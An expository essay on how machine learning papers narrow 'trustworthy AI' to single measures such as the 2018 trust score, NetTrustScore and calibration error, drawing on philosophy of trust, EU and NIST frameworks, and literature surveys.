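# How machine learning papers narrow the meaning of trustworthy AI

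## Trust, trustworthiness and what it means to narrow them

Governments, standards bodies and researchers use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people have good reason to depend on. In machine learning, the part of AI in which programs learn from examples, papers whose stated aim is trust or trustworthiness often report something more limited, such as how well a score separates a program's right answers from its wrong ones. Narrowing means using a broad word such as "trustworthy" for a result that measures only part of what the word covers, then using the broad word again in the conclusion.

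*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) is a clear case of this narrowing. A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as pictures of handwritten digits into the numbers 0 to 9. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Because a classifier can be confident and wrong, the paper proposes a different number to attach to each answer, with the word "trust" in its name. It proves theorems about this number and tests it on five standard data sets and four collections of small images. Every test checks whether high numbers pick out the classifier's right answers and low numbers pick out its mistakes. The new number did this better than the classifier's own confidence on the simpler data, but its advantage on the image collections was small or absent.

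No people took part in these experiments, yet the introduction proposes showing the number to users "to help them gauge whether they should trust the AI system". That may be a good idea, but it concerns what people ought to believe, and the experiments involve only a number and a set of labels. Knowing what the word "trust" covers before anyone measures it helps show how the proposal goes beyond the experiments.

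### A trusts B to do X

People seldom trust each other completely. Parents who trust a babysitter with their children for an evening would not let the same person rewire the house. The political theorist Russell Hardin expressed this as "A trusts B to do X", a formula quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. A is the trustor and B is the trustee. Other philosophers keep the three-part relation but define the third part differently. For Annette Baier it is some valued thing that A leaves in B's care, and for others it is a domain, such as money or medical advice. Karen Jones, whose objection appears in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Trust*, argues that the formula misses "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. Someone who no longer feels safe on the street has lost a kind of trust that can't be described by listing people and tasks. But trust in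 a particular AI system nearly always concerns a task, so the formula fits well enough.

Whether it is sensible to trust something can depend on who is trusting it (A) and what they are trusting it to do (X). Suppose a classifier labels photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious, and is right 95 times in 100. A dermatologist uses it to decide which patients to see first, and will see all of them within the month. Someone at home uses it to decide whether to see a doctor at all. The dermatologist will probably catch its mistakes, but the person at home may not find out until too late. It could easily be sensible for the dermatologist to trust the classifier and foolish for the person at home to do so. Calling the classifier trustworthy without specifying A and X leaves out this difference.

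Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, consisting of the qualities that make trusting it well placed. People can trust a swindler and fail to trust an honest newcomer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, because the trustor has good reasons for it, from trust that is well-grounded, because the trustee really is trustworthy. Even a careful person with good evidence can have the first without the second.

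The third word is reliance, which means acting on the supposition that something will perform as expected. It requires neither certainty nor warm feeling. People rely on alarm clocks and are disappointed when one fails, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. Most philosophers therefore hold that trust is reliance plus something more, though they disagree about what that is (goodwill is one candidate). Researchers who study how people take advice from AI make a similar distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as the user's subjective attitude and reliance as behaviour, seen in whether the user accepts or rejects each piece of the system's advice. Someone can rely on a system without trusting it. A clerk may think poorly of the invoice-checking program their employer installed but use it all day because there is no other way to get through the work.

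"Trustworthiness" is also ambiguous. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that researchers use the word both for an objective attribute of the trustee and for the trustor's perception of it. A questionnaire that asks users how trustworthy they find a chatbot measures perception. Users can be wrong, and a high rating is a bad sign when the chatbot is untrustworthy.

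### Constructs and the procedures that measure them

Depression, like trust, is abstract, and researchers who want to measure it cannot see it directly. A clinic therefore gives patients a questionnaire with nine questions about the past two weeks, covering symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest. Each answer is worth zero to three points, and the patient's score is the total. Depression is the construct, the abstract quality the clinic wants to know about. The questionnaire and its scoring rule are the operationalisation, the procedure the clinic uses to measure it.

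A score on a depression questionnaire is useful, but it is not the same thing as depression. A patient who sleeps badly because of back pain still gets points for poor sleep. If a new mattress lowers the total from 12 to 9, the score has fallen, but the depression may well not have improved. Thermometers measure temperature so well that people can safely treat the reading as the temperature itself. Most constructs in the study of people are more like depression. Researchers can test how well a measurement captures its construct, for benchmarks as much as for questionnaires.

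Researchers already measure trust in AI in several competing ways. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), which develops a new questionnaire, compares earlier ones. A 2021 scale for conversational AI divides trust into competence, benevolence and integrity. A 2025 scale for automated and AI systems divides it into confidence, reliability and global trust, and treats the intention to rely on the system as a related but separate outcome. A 2026 scale for universities includes user control among its dimensions. If two teams studied the same chatbot, one with the 2021 scale and the other with the 2025 scale, both would report a figure for "trust", but only the first would have measured the chatbot's apparent benevolence as a separate dimension. Neither team would be wrong, since every measure leaves something out, but readers need to know which scale each team used.

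### How "trustworthy AI" became a policy phrase

The phrase owes much of its currency to the European Union. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body of 52 experts that the European Commission had set up, presented its guidelines after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments on the first draft. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and a system should meet seven requirements:

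- people can make informed decisions about the system and keep control of it
- it is technically robust and safe
- it protects privacy and limits who has access to data
- its workings and limitations are open to view (transparency)
- it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone
- it serves the well-being of society and the environment
- someone answers for what it does (accountability)

The seven requirements are broad. Accountability includes a means of redress for people a system has harmed, and societal well-being includes future generations and other living beings. Accuracy, the focus of much machine learning research, is one part of a single requirement, technical robustness and safety. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems. By then the OECD and the G20 had also put the phrase "trustworthy AI" into their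 AI principles.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for standards and measurement, followed in 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. The first is "valid and reliable", which means that a system does its intended job and goes on doing it. The others are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; workings and outputs that people can understand; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics, but a system that works may still not be trustworthy. NIST's examples of undesirable systems include accurate ones that nobody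 can interpret and secure ones that are unfair.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is still in force, but its wording may change. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In April 2026, NIST still used the framework's definitions of the trustworthiness characteristics as the basis for a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure.

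Both documents define trustworthy AI by a list of qualities, some of them qualities of systems and others of the processes around the systems, such as auditing and oversight. The practical reason is that a regulator or a buyer can ask for evidence on each item in a list, which nobody can do with "an attitude of A towards B". However, a list describes B and includes little about A or X. The texts around the lists partly fill this gap. The European Commission wants explanations adapted to the person who receives them, and NIST wants organisations to balance the characteristics according to the system's context of use. NIST also calls trustworthiness "a social concept" and states that dealing with the characteristics one at a time will not ensure it. But it is easy to quote a list without the text around it, or a single item without the rest of the list.

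Researchers and policymakers do not always mean the same thing by these words. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked into trustworthy-AI research because it suspected that the two groups might be "talking past each other", using the same key terms with different meanings.

### Four steps of narrowing

A paper can get from trust to a single number in four steps. A reader can look for each of them separately.

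1. The authors turn the relation into a property of the model. "A trusts B to do X" becomes "B is trustworthy", and the people who would do the trusting drop out, often along with the task.
2. They reduce the property to one quality. Trustworthiness might include competence, fairness, honesty and a good deal else, and the paper takes up one of these, for instance giving right answers.
3. They reduce the quality to one score, which is the operationalisation.
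4. They state the conclusion in the broad word. The score went up, and the paper reports more trustworthy AI.

The first three steps are ordinary research practice, since nobody can study everything at once. A paper that took these steps and then reported "our score finds more of the classifier's mistakes" would not have narrowed the meaning of trustworthiness in its conclusion. The fourth step makes the difference, because a reader who sees only the title and the last paragraph cannot know that the other three came before it.

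All four are visible in the paper by Jiang and colleagues. The introduction moves from users who wonder whether to trust an AI system to "a classifier's trustworthiness for a particular testing example", which is a property of the classifier and one input. In the experiments, that property amounts to whether the classifier is right. A single number then stands for how likely the classifier is to be right, and the conclusion presents this number as an "effective way to judge if one should trust the prediction". Jiang and colleagues define the number exactly, so readers can tell what it measures. They also judge one answer at a time instead of certifying the whole classifier, and they limit their claim of success to data of low and middling complexity. But whether someone should trust a prediction depends on who they are and on the consequences of a mistake, and the calculation includes neither.

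The pattern continues in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026), which studies a program that reads brain scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The program outlines the tumour and predicts its grade and two of its genetic features. The researchers trained it on 1,466 cases, tested it on 236 others, and examined several ways for it to report how uncertain it is. Doctors need this information to know which scans to look at again. The researchers also combined the uncertainty about the outline and the predictions into a "trust score" (different from the 2018 one). This score did not consistently beat the uncertainty of the predictions alone at choosing which cases the program should answer and which it should decline. They concluded that the uncertainty of the predictions is "the most informative operational indicator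 of trust".

The comparison itself is sound, but "trust" in that last phrase has come to mean detecting errors. The paper compared indicators by how well they flagged the program's mistakes, which could not show whether radiologists trusted the program or whether they would have been right to. The wording is more guarded elsewhere. The title includes "towards", and in the abstract, measures of uncertainty are "a key requirement" for trustworthy AI, which leaves room for other requirements. A paper can use the broad word carefully in one sentence and loosely in another, so it makes more sense to look for the steps in particular claims than to sort whole papers into narrow and broad.

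Narrowing can be harmless. Computational pathology uses programs to analyse images of tissue. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), researchers in the field have used the 2018 number for quality assurance and triage, which means deciding which of a program's outputs a person should review. For that purpose it hardly matters that the number has "trust" in its name, because a pathologist choosing what to check first needs a number that ranks doubtful outputs above safe ones.

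Each laboratory has to find out whether the score really does rank outputs that way. The same review recommends setting the threshold separately for each hospital or scanner, and comparing the scores with known errors and with how often pathologists disagree. It also warns that the score can be high when the program has based its answer on an artefact, an accidental feature of the image unrelated to the disease. Once a laboratory has made these checks, a high score is decent evidence that an output can wait. If a hospital skips them and reads "high trust" as permission to leave the pathologist out, the narrow meaning of the word could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

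## What surveys of the literature show about how papers use trust words

The 2018 trust score and the glioma study show what narrowing looks like in individual papers, but a few examples can't show how common it is. Several teams have surveyed the literature, some by counting keywords in millions of abstracts and others by reading a few dozen papers closely. They weren't studying narrowing specifically, so their numbers are only indirect evidence of it.

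### Suitcase words

Before anyone counted loose words in machine learning papers, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised them in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, along with other habits of their field. One problem they describe is the suggestive definition, where researchers give a technique a name that already has an everyday meaning, such as "curiosity" or "fear", and the everyday connotations carry over without anyone arguing for them. Another is the overuse of suitcase words, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack many meanings together. "Interpretability" is one, so two papers that discuss it may mean different things.

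Of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples, fairness is the closest to trust. Researchers borrowed terms such as "disparate impact" from legal doctrine and used them to name simple equations, so "fairness" and "discrimination" came to mean statistics of a model's predictions. Lipton and Steinhardt thought this misled policymakers about how easy it is to build ethical requirements into machine learning. "Trust" is not among their examples, but a number called a "trust score" is a suggestive definition, and "trustworthy" is a suitcase word that covers at least seven characteristics, going by NIST's list.

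Lipton and Steinhardt gave examples but did not report how often the habits occurred, and they said they could only speculate that the habits were spreading. They preferred to criticise their own papers and those of established researchers, to avoid singling out students. They also thought suitcase words had a use. "Artificial intelligence" may be a good name for a university department, but such a word causes problems when it becomes a term in a technical argument.

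### Counting keywords in 2.3 million papers

Probasco, Toney and Curlee of CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, made the largest count of trust words in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They merged six collections of research papers and used a classifier to identify 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. Then they searched the titles and abstracts for 13 keywords drawn mostly from NIST's framework, including "reliability", "privacy", "fairness" and "trust". They left out "valid" and "accurate" because nearly every AI paper aims for valid and accurate results.

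At least one keyword appeared in 322,209 papers, or 14% of the total. (One passage misprints this as 332,209, as does a later conference paper by the same team.) Only 12% of those papers used more than one keyword. In 2021, "reliability" appeared in 14,812 papers and "accountability" in 276.

In the count, 88% of papers have only one of the 13 keywords, so few abstracts mention several of these qualities together. This does not show that each paper reduced trustworthiness to one quality. A paper that claims robustness and tests for it, for example, has not narrowed anything. Narrowing requires a broad word in the conclusion, and most of the 13 keywords name particular qualities.

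The keyword searches also returned many papers that have little to do with trustworthy AI. To see how many, Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all, and compared each paper's use of the keyword with NIST's definition.

| Keyword | How the 50 most cited papers used it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Over half fitted NIST's definition; about a third used AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
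| Safety | About half fitted; the others used AI to improve safety elsewhere, for example in construction or medicine |
| Security | About half applied AI to security problems such as cyberattacks; eight mentioned security in passing, as in "food security" |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds meant a technical part of a learning algorithm; the rest meant racial or gender bias, or ways of dealing with bias |
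| Resilience | Two-thirds fitted; about a third concerned the resilience of something else, in one case pigs |

The technical senses of "bias" have nothing to do with discrimination. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a program generalise from its examples, and the "biases" in "weights and biases" are adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The report's summary describes the technical and discrimination-related uses as evenly split, but the body puts the technical share at nearly two-thirds. If the most cited papers are typical, counting every "bias" paper as research on discrimination would overestimate the amount of that research by a factor of two or three. Probasco and colleagues don't claim that those papers are typical, so there is no simple way to correct the total of 322,209.

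In a follow-up, CSET grouped papers by whom they cite. "Reliability", "safety" and "robustness" appeared across AI research, whereas "transparency", "explainability" and "privacy" were concentrated in fewer groups. CSET favours the explanation that researchers in every area use reliability and robustness as ordinary measures of a system, while transparency and privacy are more like specialities. The abstracts fit this explanation, since many of the most cited "reliability" papers used a phrase like "our method produces reliable results" to recommend a result, not to name a research topic.

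### Where researchers and governments agree

In *Trust Issues*, the same team (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) then compared the research with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They were concerned that researchers and policymakers use the same words differently. They found "broad agreement" in how the documents used the terms, and thought the two communities could overcome the differences in definition. The larger difference was in emphasis. Accountability was one of the most frequent terms in the policy documents and the least frequent in the research.

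For most of the keywords, most of the influential papers about AI's own qualities used the word roughly as NIST does. This is evidence against one version of the complaint about trust words, that machine learning researchers have replaced the public meanings with private ones.

However, a paper can use a word correctly without having the results to support it. NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Toney-Wails and colleagues counted "our method produces reliable results" as a use that fits this definition. The meaning does fit, but the experiments behind such a claim may consist of a single test on one data set, with no period of time involved. Toney-Wails and colleagues read titles and abstracts, not the experiments, so their study can't show whether any particular paper overclaims.

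The results for the keyword "trust" are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. Of the 50 most cited papers that used it, 40 also used another of the keywords, most often "privacy", "security" or "explainability". These papers may have reduced trust to privacy, which would be the second step of narrowing, or they may have used the other keyword to carefully name the exact quality meant.

The corpus also stops in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't show how researchers use trust words for chatbots or for agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

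### Transparency at the ethics conferences

Mehrotra and colleagues searched the full text of papers, not just abstracts, but their sample was much smaller. They looked for the word "trustworthiness" in the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two conferences on AI ethics. They screened 235 papers, kept 43 that discussed the subject substantially, and recorded which qualities from an international standard on trustworthiness each one mentioned. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 21 papers, followed by accountability and explainability in 12 each. Safety and reliability appeared in three each.

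The favoured quality differs by community. In the broad corpus, the most common trust-related words are "reliability" and "robustness", which are about whether a system keeps working. At the ethics conferences, the most common is transparency, which is about whether people can see what the system is and does. The contrast comes partly from the methods, since one team counted keywords in abstracts and the other coded whole papers. It also comes partly from the conferences' focus, since FAccT stands for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Still, a system can be transparent and fail often, or run for years without anyone understanding it, so two papers could both report progress on trustworthy AI without having measured any of the same qualities.

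Probasco and colleagues checked what 11 leading AI conferences asked for in their calls for papers. None of the calls mentioned accountability in 2019, but six did in 2023. Reliability, the most common keyword in the literature, did not appear in any of the conferences' track titles. The organisers of the technical conferences were asking for some of the same things as the ethics community, whatever researchers were writing about at the time.

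Mehrotra and colleagues also looked for verification, meaning objective evidence that a system has the quality in question, and validation, meaning similar evidence from real-world use. They found no explicit sign of either in 34 of the 43 papers. (They write "nearly half" in their discussion section, but 34 of 43 is about four in five.) About a third of the 43 papers were normative, meaning they argued about what trustworthiness ought to involve, and a philosophical argument contains no measurement to validate. Even if all of the normative papers are among the 34, roughly 20 of the 29 empirical papers still lack explicit verification or validation.

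Some papers measured users' attitudes with a questionnaire, others measured how often participants' answers agreed with the AI's, and others measured the program's competence with error statistics. Papers used the word "trustworthiness" for both the users' attitudes and the program's competence, which Mehrotra and colleagues call a "problematic conflation" of trust with trustworthiness.

Mehrotra and colleagues' selection of papers probably makes the field look better than it is. They excluded papers that discuss the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed some of the loosest uses of the word. People who publish at ethics conferences, which the review covers, also have more reason than most to think about what trust means. Mehrotra and colleagues propose extending the review to the big technical conferences,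 NeurIPS, ICML, IJCAI and AAAI, where papers like the one on the 2018 trust score appear.

### Asking people whether they trust AI

One body of research does consider the trustor. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) gathered studies that measured people's trust in an AI system, from robots and self-driving cars to chatbots. They narrowed 15,144 search results to 1,156 studies published between 2000 and 2023. They mapped the field through its citations, then read 128 of the most cited studies, up to ten from each discipline.

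Researchers who recruited participants didn't always have a clear idea of what to ask them. They used no theoretical model of trust in 56 of the 128 studies, and they derived their hypotheses about trust in AI from a theory of trust in only six. In 88 studies they measured trust once, although a person's trust in a machine can change with every mistake it makes. They wrote their own questions in 35 studies. The most popular ready-made questionnaire, used in 17 studies, dates from 2000, and its developers had not validated it.

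*"Why Should I Trust You?"*, a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, is the most cited of the 1,156 studies, with 9,120 citations by May 2023. It introduced LIME, a method for explaining why a program made a particular prediction. According to Benk and colleagues, the paper never defines trust. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust a given prediction, or had them choose between classifiers and counted the chosen one as the trusted one.

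Benk and colleagues ask whether "trust" has become "simply a convenient word", and whether researchers treat it as one more performance figure to improve. Their evidence gives more reason to ask these questions than to answer yes. A study without a theory of trust can still measure something real, since asking people whether they trust a program is a reasonable way to learn their attitude. Of the 128 studies, 74 used standardised questionnaires. But the studies are hard to compare, because one team may count choosing a classifier as trust while another asks about confidence in a car.

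### The study nobody has done

No published survey seems to have coded AI papers for the gap between the trust they claim and what they measure, or tracked that gap over time. Even a typical example, the 2018 paper on the trust score, falls outside the review by Benk and colleagues because it has no participants, and outside the survey by Mehrotra and colleagues because it did not appear at either of the conferences they covered. It belongs in the CSET count, but only as one occurrence of the keyword "trust".

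The closest precedent comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make a program's decisions understandable. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) compared claims of explainability with the evidence for them. They found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability and picked out 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each paper. The team then removed 16 off-topic papers. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method on people and 109 had not. Some of the 109 had used human data only for training, and others counted their method as explainable by design.

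The "fewer than 1%" in the title is 128 divided by 18,254. This figure is much weaker than it looks, because Suh and colleagues did not read 18,001 of those papers. They assumed that these papers contained no test on people because their titles and abstracts lacked the search phrases, but the published search terms don't include "user study", a very common name for such a test. An earlier survey they cite found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated with users. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. The more reliable result is that 109 of the 237 papers whose abstracts suggested human evaluation, close to half, contained none.

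Other surveys provide part of what is needed. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) codes 57 FAccT papers by who trusts, what they trust and on what basis, but not by what each paper measured. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) sorts by topic 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trust in language technology. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) is the only survey here that tracks wording over a long period. It reports that sensational language in NeurIPS abstracts rose by about 50% between 2015 and 2024. This agrees with what Lipton and Steinhardt suspected, but it concerns sensational language in general rather than trust words in particular.

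A study of the gap between what papers claim and what they measure would have to use whole papers, because the claim tends to be in the abstract or conclusion and the measurement in the experiments. One group of readers could see only the claims and note who is supposed to trust what, for which task, and because of which qualities. A second group could see only the experiments and note what the researchers measured. The trust words would be blacked out for this group, because a reader who has just seen "trustworthy" in the title may take an error rate as a measure of trustworthiness. The readers would have to score each claim separately, since the wording can vary within a paper, as in the glioma paper, where the abstract is more carefully worded than the conclusion.

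Readers would also disagree at first. In the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, agreement between readers rose after repeated discussion from a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.91, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more than by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly. Language models could do some of the labelling, but not yet the contested cases. Two models labelled the workshop papers in *From Interpretability to Control* with an overall accuracy above 90%, but their agreement with the human reader on "machine ethics and safety" had a kappa of only about 0.5.

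To follow the gap over time, researchers would need random samples from the same conferences in different years, including the years since 2021, all scored by the same rules. By the usual statistical standards, about 360 papers from each period would be enough to detect a rise in overclaiming from 30% to 40%. The study would also need a comparison group of papers that claim plainer qualities, such as speed or accuracy. If those papers overstate their results just as often, the problem lies mostly in how machine learning researchers write conclusions, rather than in their use of the word "trust".

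## Trust as a confidence score

The confidence that most classifiers attach to each answer is the obvious measure of trust, but it is often too high. It can also rank answers wrongly, so that answers with 95% confidence are no more reliable than answers with 85%. Rescaling can lower the confidences to a sensible level, but it usually leaves their ranking unchanged. Jiang and colleagues designed their 2018 trust score to address the ranking problem.

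### The 2018 trust score

Jiang and colleagues calculate the trust score from the classifier's training examples rather than from its confidence. Suppose the task is to read handwritten digits. They first discard the least typical examples of each digit. For every training image, they measure the smallest radius around it that contains ten images of the same digit, then drop a fixed fraction of the images with the largest radius. This leaves a dense region of typical 3s, another of typical 8s, and so on.

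The second step comes when the classifier labels a new image, say as a 3. The score is a ratio of two distances:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

If the classifier calls an image a 3, and the nearest typical 3 is at a distance of 2 while the nearest typical 8 is at a distance of 6, the score is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. If it had called the same image an 8, the score would have been 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. Any score below 1 means that another digit is closer than the one the classifier chose, which is a warning that the answer may be wrong. The score has no upper limit and isn't a probability, so it is only useful for ranking answers, and a score of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

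On simpler data, the score outperformed the classifier's own confidence for three kinds of classifier, but its lead shrank as the classifier became more accurate. Jiang and colleagues link the weak results on images to the number of dimensions, which is how many numbers describe each input (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels). They call the result on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, "essentially a negative result".

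The theorem behind the score is also more limited than the score's name suggests. It compares the classifier with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most likely category. Given enough data, and some assumptions about how the categories are spread out, a high score means that the two probably agree and a low score means that they probably disagree. But even the best possible classifier can be wrong. If 60% of the digits with a certain kind of smudge are 7s and 40% are 1s, it always answers 7 and is wrong 40% of the time. A high score for 7 would show that the answer was sensible, but not that it was correct. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that the score can predict misclassification, only that it can pick out unreasonable decisions.

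Later researchers improved the method and kept the vocabulary. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, objected that the 2018 ratio is a fixed formula that cannot learn from data. They trained a small network to combine an input's neighbours with the classifier's probabilities, and it beat the older score. They call the task "trustworthiness prediction" and define the ideal score as 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. They mention that other researchers call the same task "failure prediction" or "misclassification detection". Those names describe the task exactly, whereas a reader could reasonably expect a trustworthiness score to show whether a system is fair or honest.

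### One number for a whole network

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, wanted a single trust score for an entire neural network so that practitioners and regulators could compare networks. They began with a thought experiment about an oracle who knows every correct answer and watches someone else take a test. They assumed that the oracle would trust this person less for being confident about a wrong answer or hesitant about a right one. They cite psychology studies in which participants thought less well of people who had been confident and wrong, but nobody rated a neural network for the paper.

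Their measure, NetTrustScore, turns the two assumptions into arithmetic. A right answer earns the network's confidence in it, and a wrong answer earns one minus the confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one earns 0.1. NetTrustScore is the average over the whole test. (The full formula raises each part to a power that users can adjust, but Wong and colleagues set both powers to 1.)

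They tried it on four networks that recognise objects in photographs, using 2,500 images.

| Network | Answers right | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |

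ResNet-50 had the top published score, 0.776. It averaged 0.887 when it was right and 1 − 0.565 = 0.435 when it was wrong, so its overall score should be 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × 0.435, or about 0.777. The difference is only due to rounding.

The trust measure ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy does. Four is a small sample, and the two rankings might differ for other networks. ResNet-50, the top-ranked network, was also the most confident when wrong. Wong and colleagues point out that this narrowed its lead over MobileNet-V2, but the penalty was small because only a quarter of its answers were wrong.

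MobileNet-V2 would be the better choice for some purposes. A companion paper, *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020), supports this by arguing that another system or a person can catch a network's mistakes more easily when the network is less confident in them. This is a reason to look at the two confidence columns separately, which a single score prevents.

### Why NetTrustScore favours overconfidence

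NetTrustScore has a worse problem than its similarity to accuracy. Take a model that is right 70% of the time and has no way of telling its good answers from its bad ones. If it honestly gives 70% confidence every time, it scores

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If it gives 100% every time, it scores

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

The model that is certain of everything gets the highest score, although Wong and colleagues wanted to penalise overconfidence. This happens because the score is linear in confidence. Each extra percentage point of confidence gains a point on the 70% of answers that are right and loses a point on the 30% that are wrong. More confidence therefore raises the expected score whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong.

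The problem starts with the thought experiment, which marks someone down for hesitating over a right answer. A person who is right 70% of the time, and can't tell which times, ought to hesitate over every answer, including the right ones. Judging their hesitation on each answer by whether that answer turned out to be right penalises them for being honest about their uncertainty.

Wong and colleagues suggest that users in medicine could raise the power on the wrong answers to punish overconfidence more. This increases the advantage of the model that is always certain. With a power of 2, the calibrated model drops from 0.58 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.517, while the model that is always certain stays at 0.70 because its wrong answers already scored zero.

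Using the score as a target is risky because a developer could raise it by making a network more confident without making it more accurate. This does not mean that the four networks in the table got their scores this way.

A proper scoring rule avoids this. It is a rule under which a model gets its best average score by giving its true chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the same model, honest 70% confidence gives

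0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

and permanent certainty gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. In general, if the chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is c, the expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second part doesn't depend on c, and the first part is smallest when c equals p, so neither boasting nor false modesty helps.

### Calibrated but useless

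A model has good confidence calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. (Trust calibration, by contrast, concerns a person's trust in a system.) Researchers often summarise the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy as the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of all the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

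Confidence scores can have an expected calibration error of zero and still be of little use. Suppose two programs each read 1,000 scans and get 700 right. The first gives 70% confidence for every scan. The second gives 95% for half of them and 45% for the other half, and is right at those rates. Both have an expected calibration error of zero. If a doctor has time to recheck only 500 scans, the first program gives no basis for choosing which ones, and about 150 mistakes will remain among the unchecked scans. With the second, the doctor can recheck the 45% half, and only about 25 mistakes will remain. The second program also has the better Brier score, about 0.15 compared with 0.21 for the first.

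A confidence score should have at least two properties. It should match the success rate, and it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Expected calibration error measures only the first property, and the 2018 trust score is designed only for the second. Neither property would make the program better at reading scans.

### When language models state their confidence

Confidence is harder to define for language models than for classifiers. A classifier's confidence comes directly from its calculations, but a language model can write a figure such as "90%" when a user asks how sure it is. This figure, which researchers call verbalised confidence, may not match anything in the calculations that produced the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether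 their answers are right, but whose written percentages are almost unrelated to it. The paper's method reads the internal estimate and steers the written confidence towards it, which reduced the calibration error in all the models tested.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were sometimes worse than older ones.

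Training can greatly improve a model's stated confidence while barely changing its competence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut a model's expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that gave 36% confidence every time would also be well calibrated, but its Brier score would be about 0.23, so the trained model's confidence does help separate right answers from wrong ones. Users would get much better warning of its mistakes. But it was still wrong almost two times in three, and a title that called it "more trustworthy" would mislead most readers.

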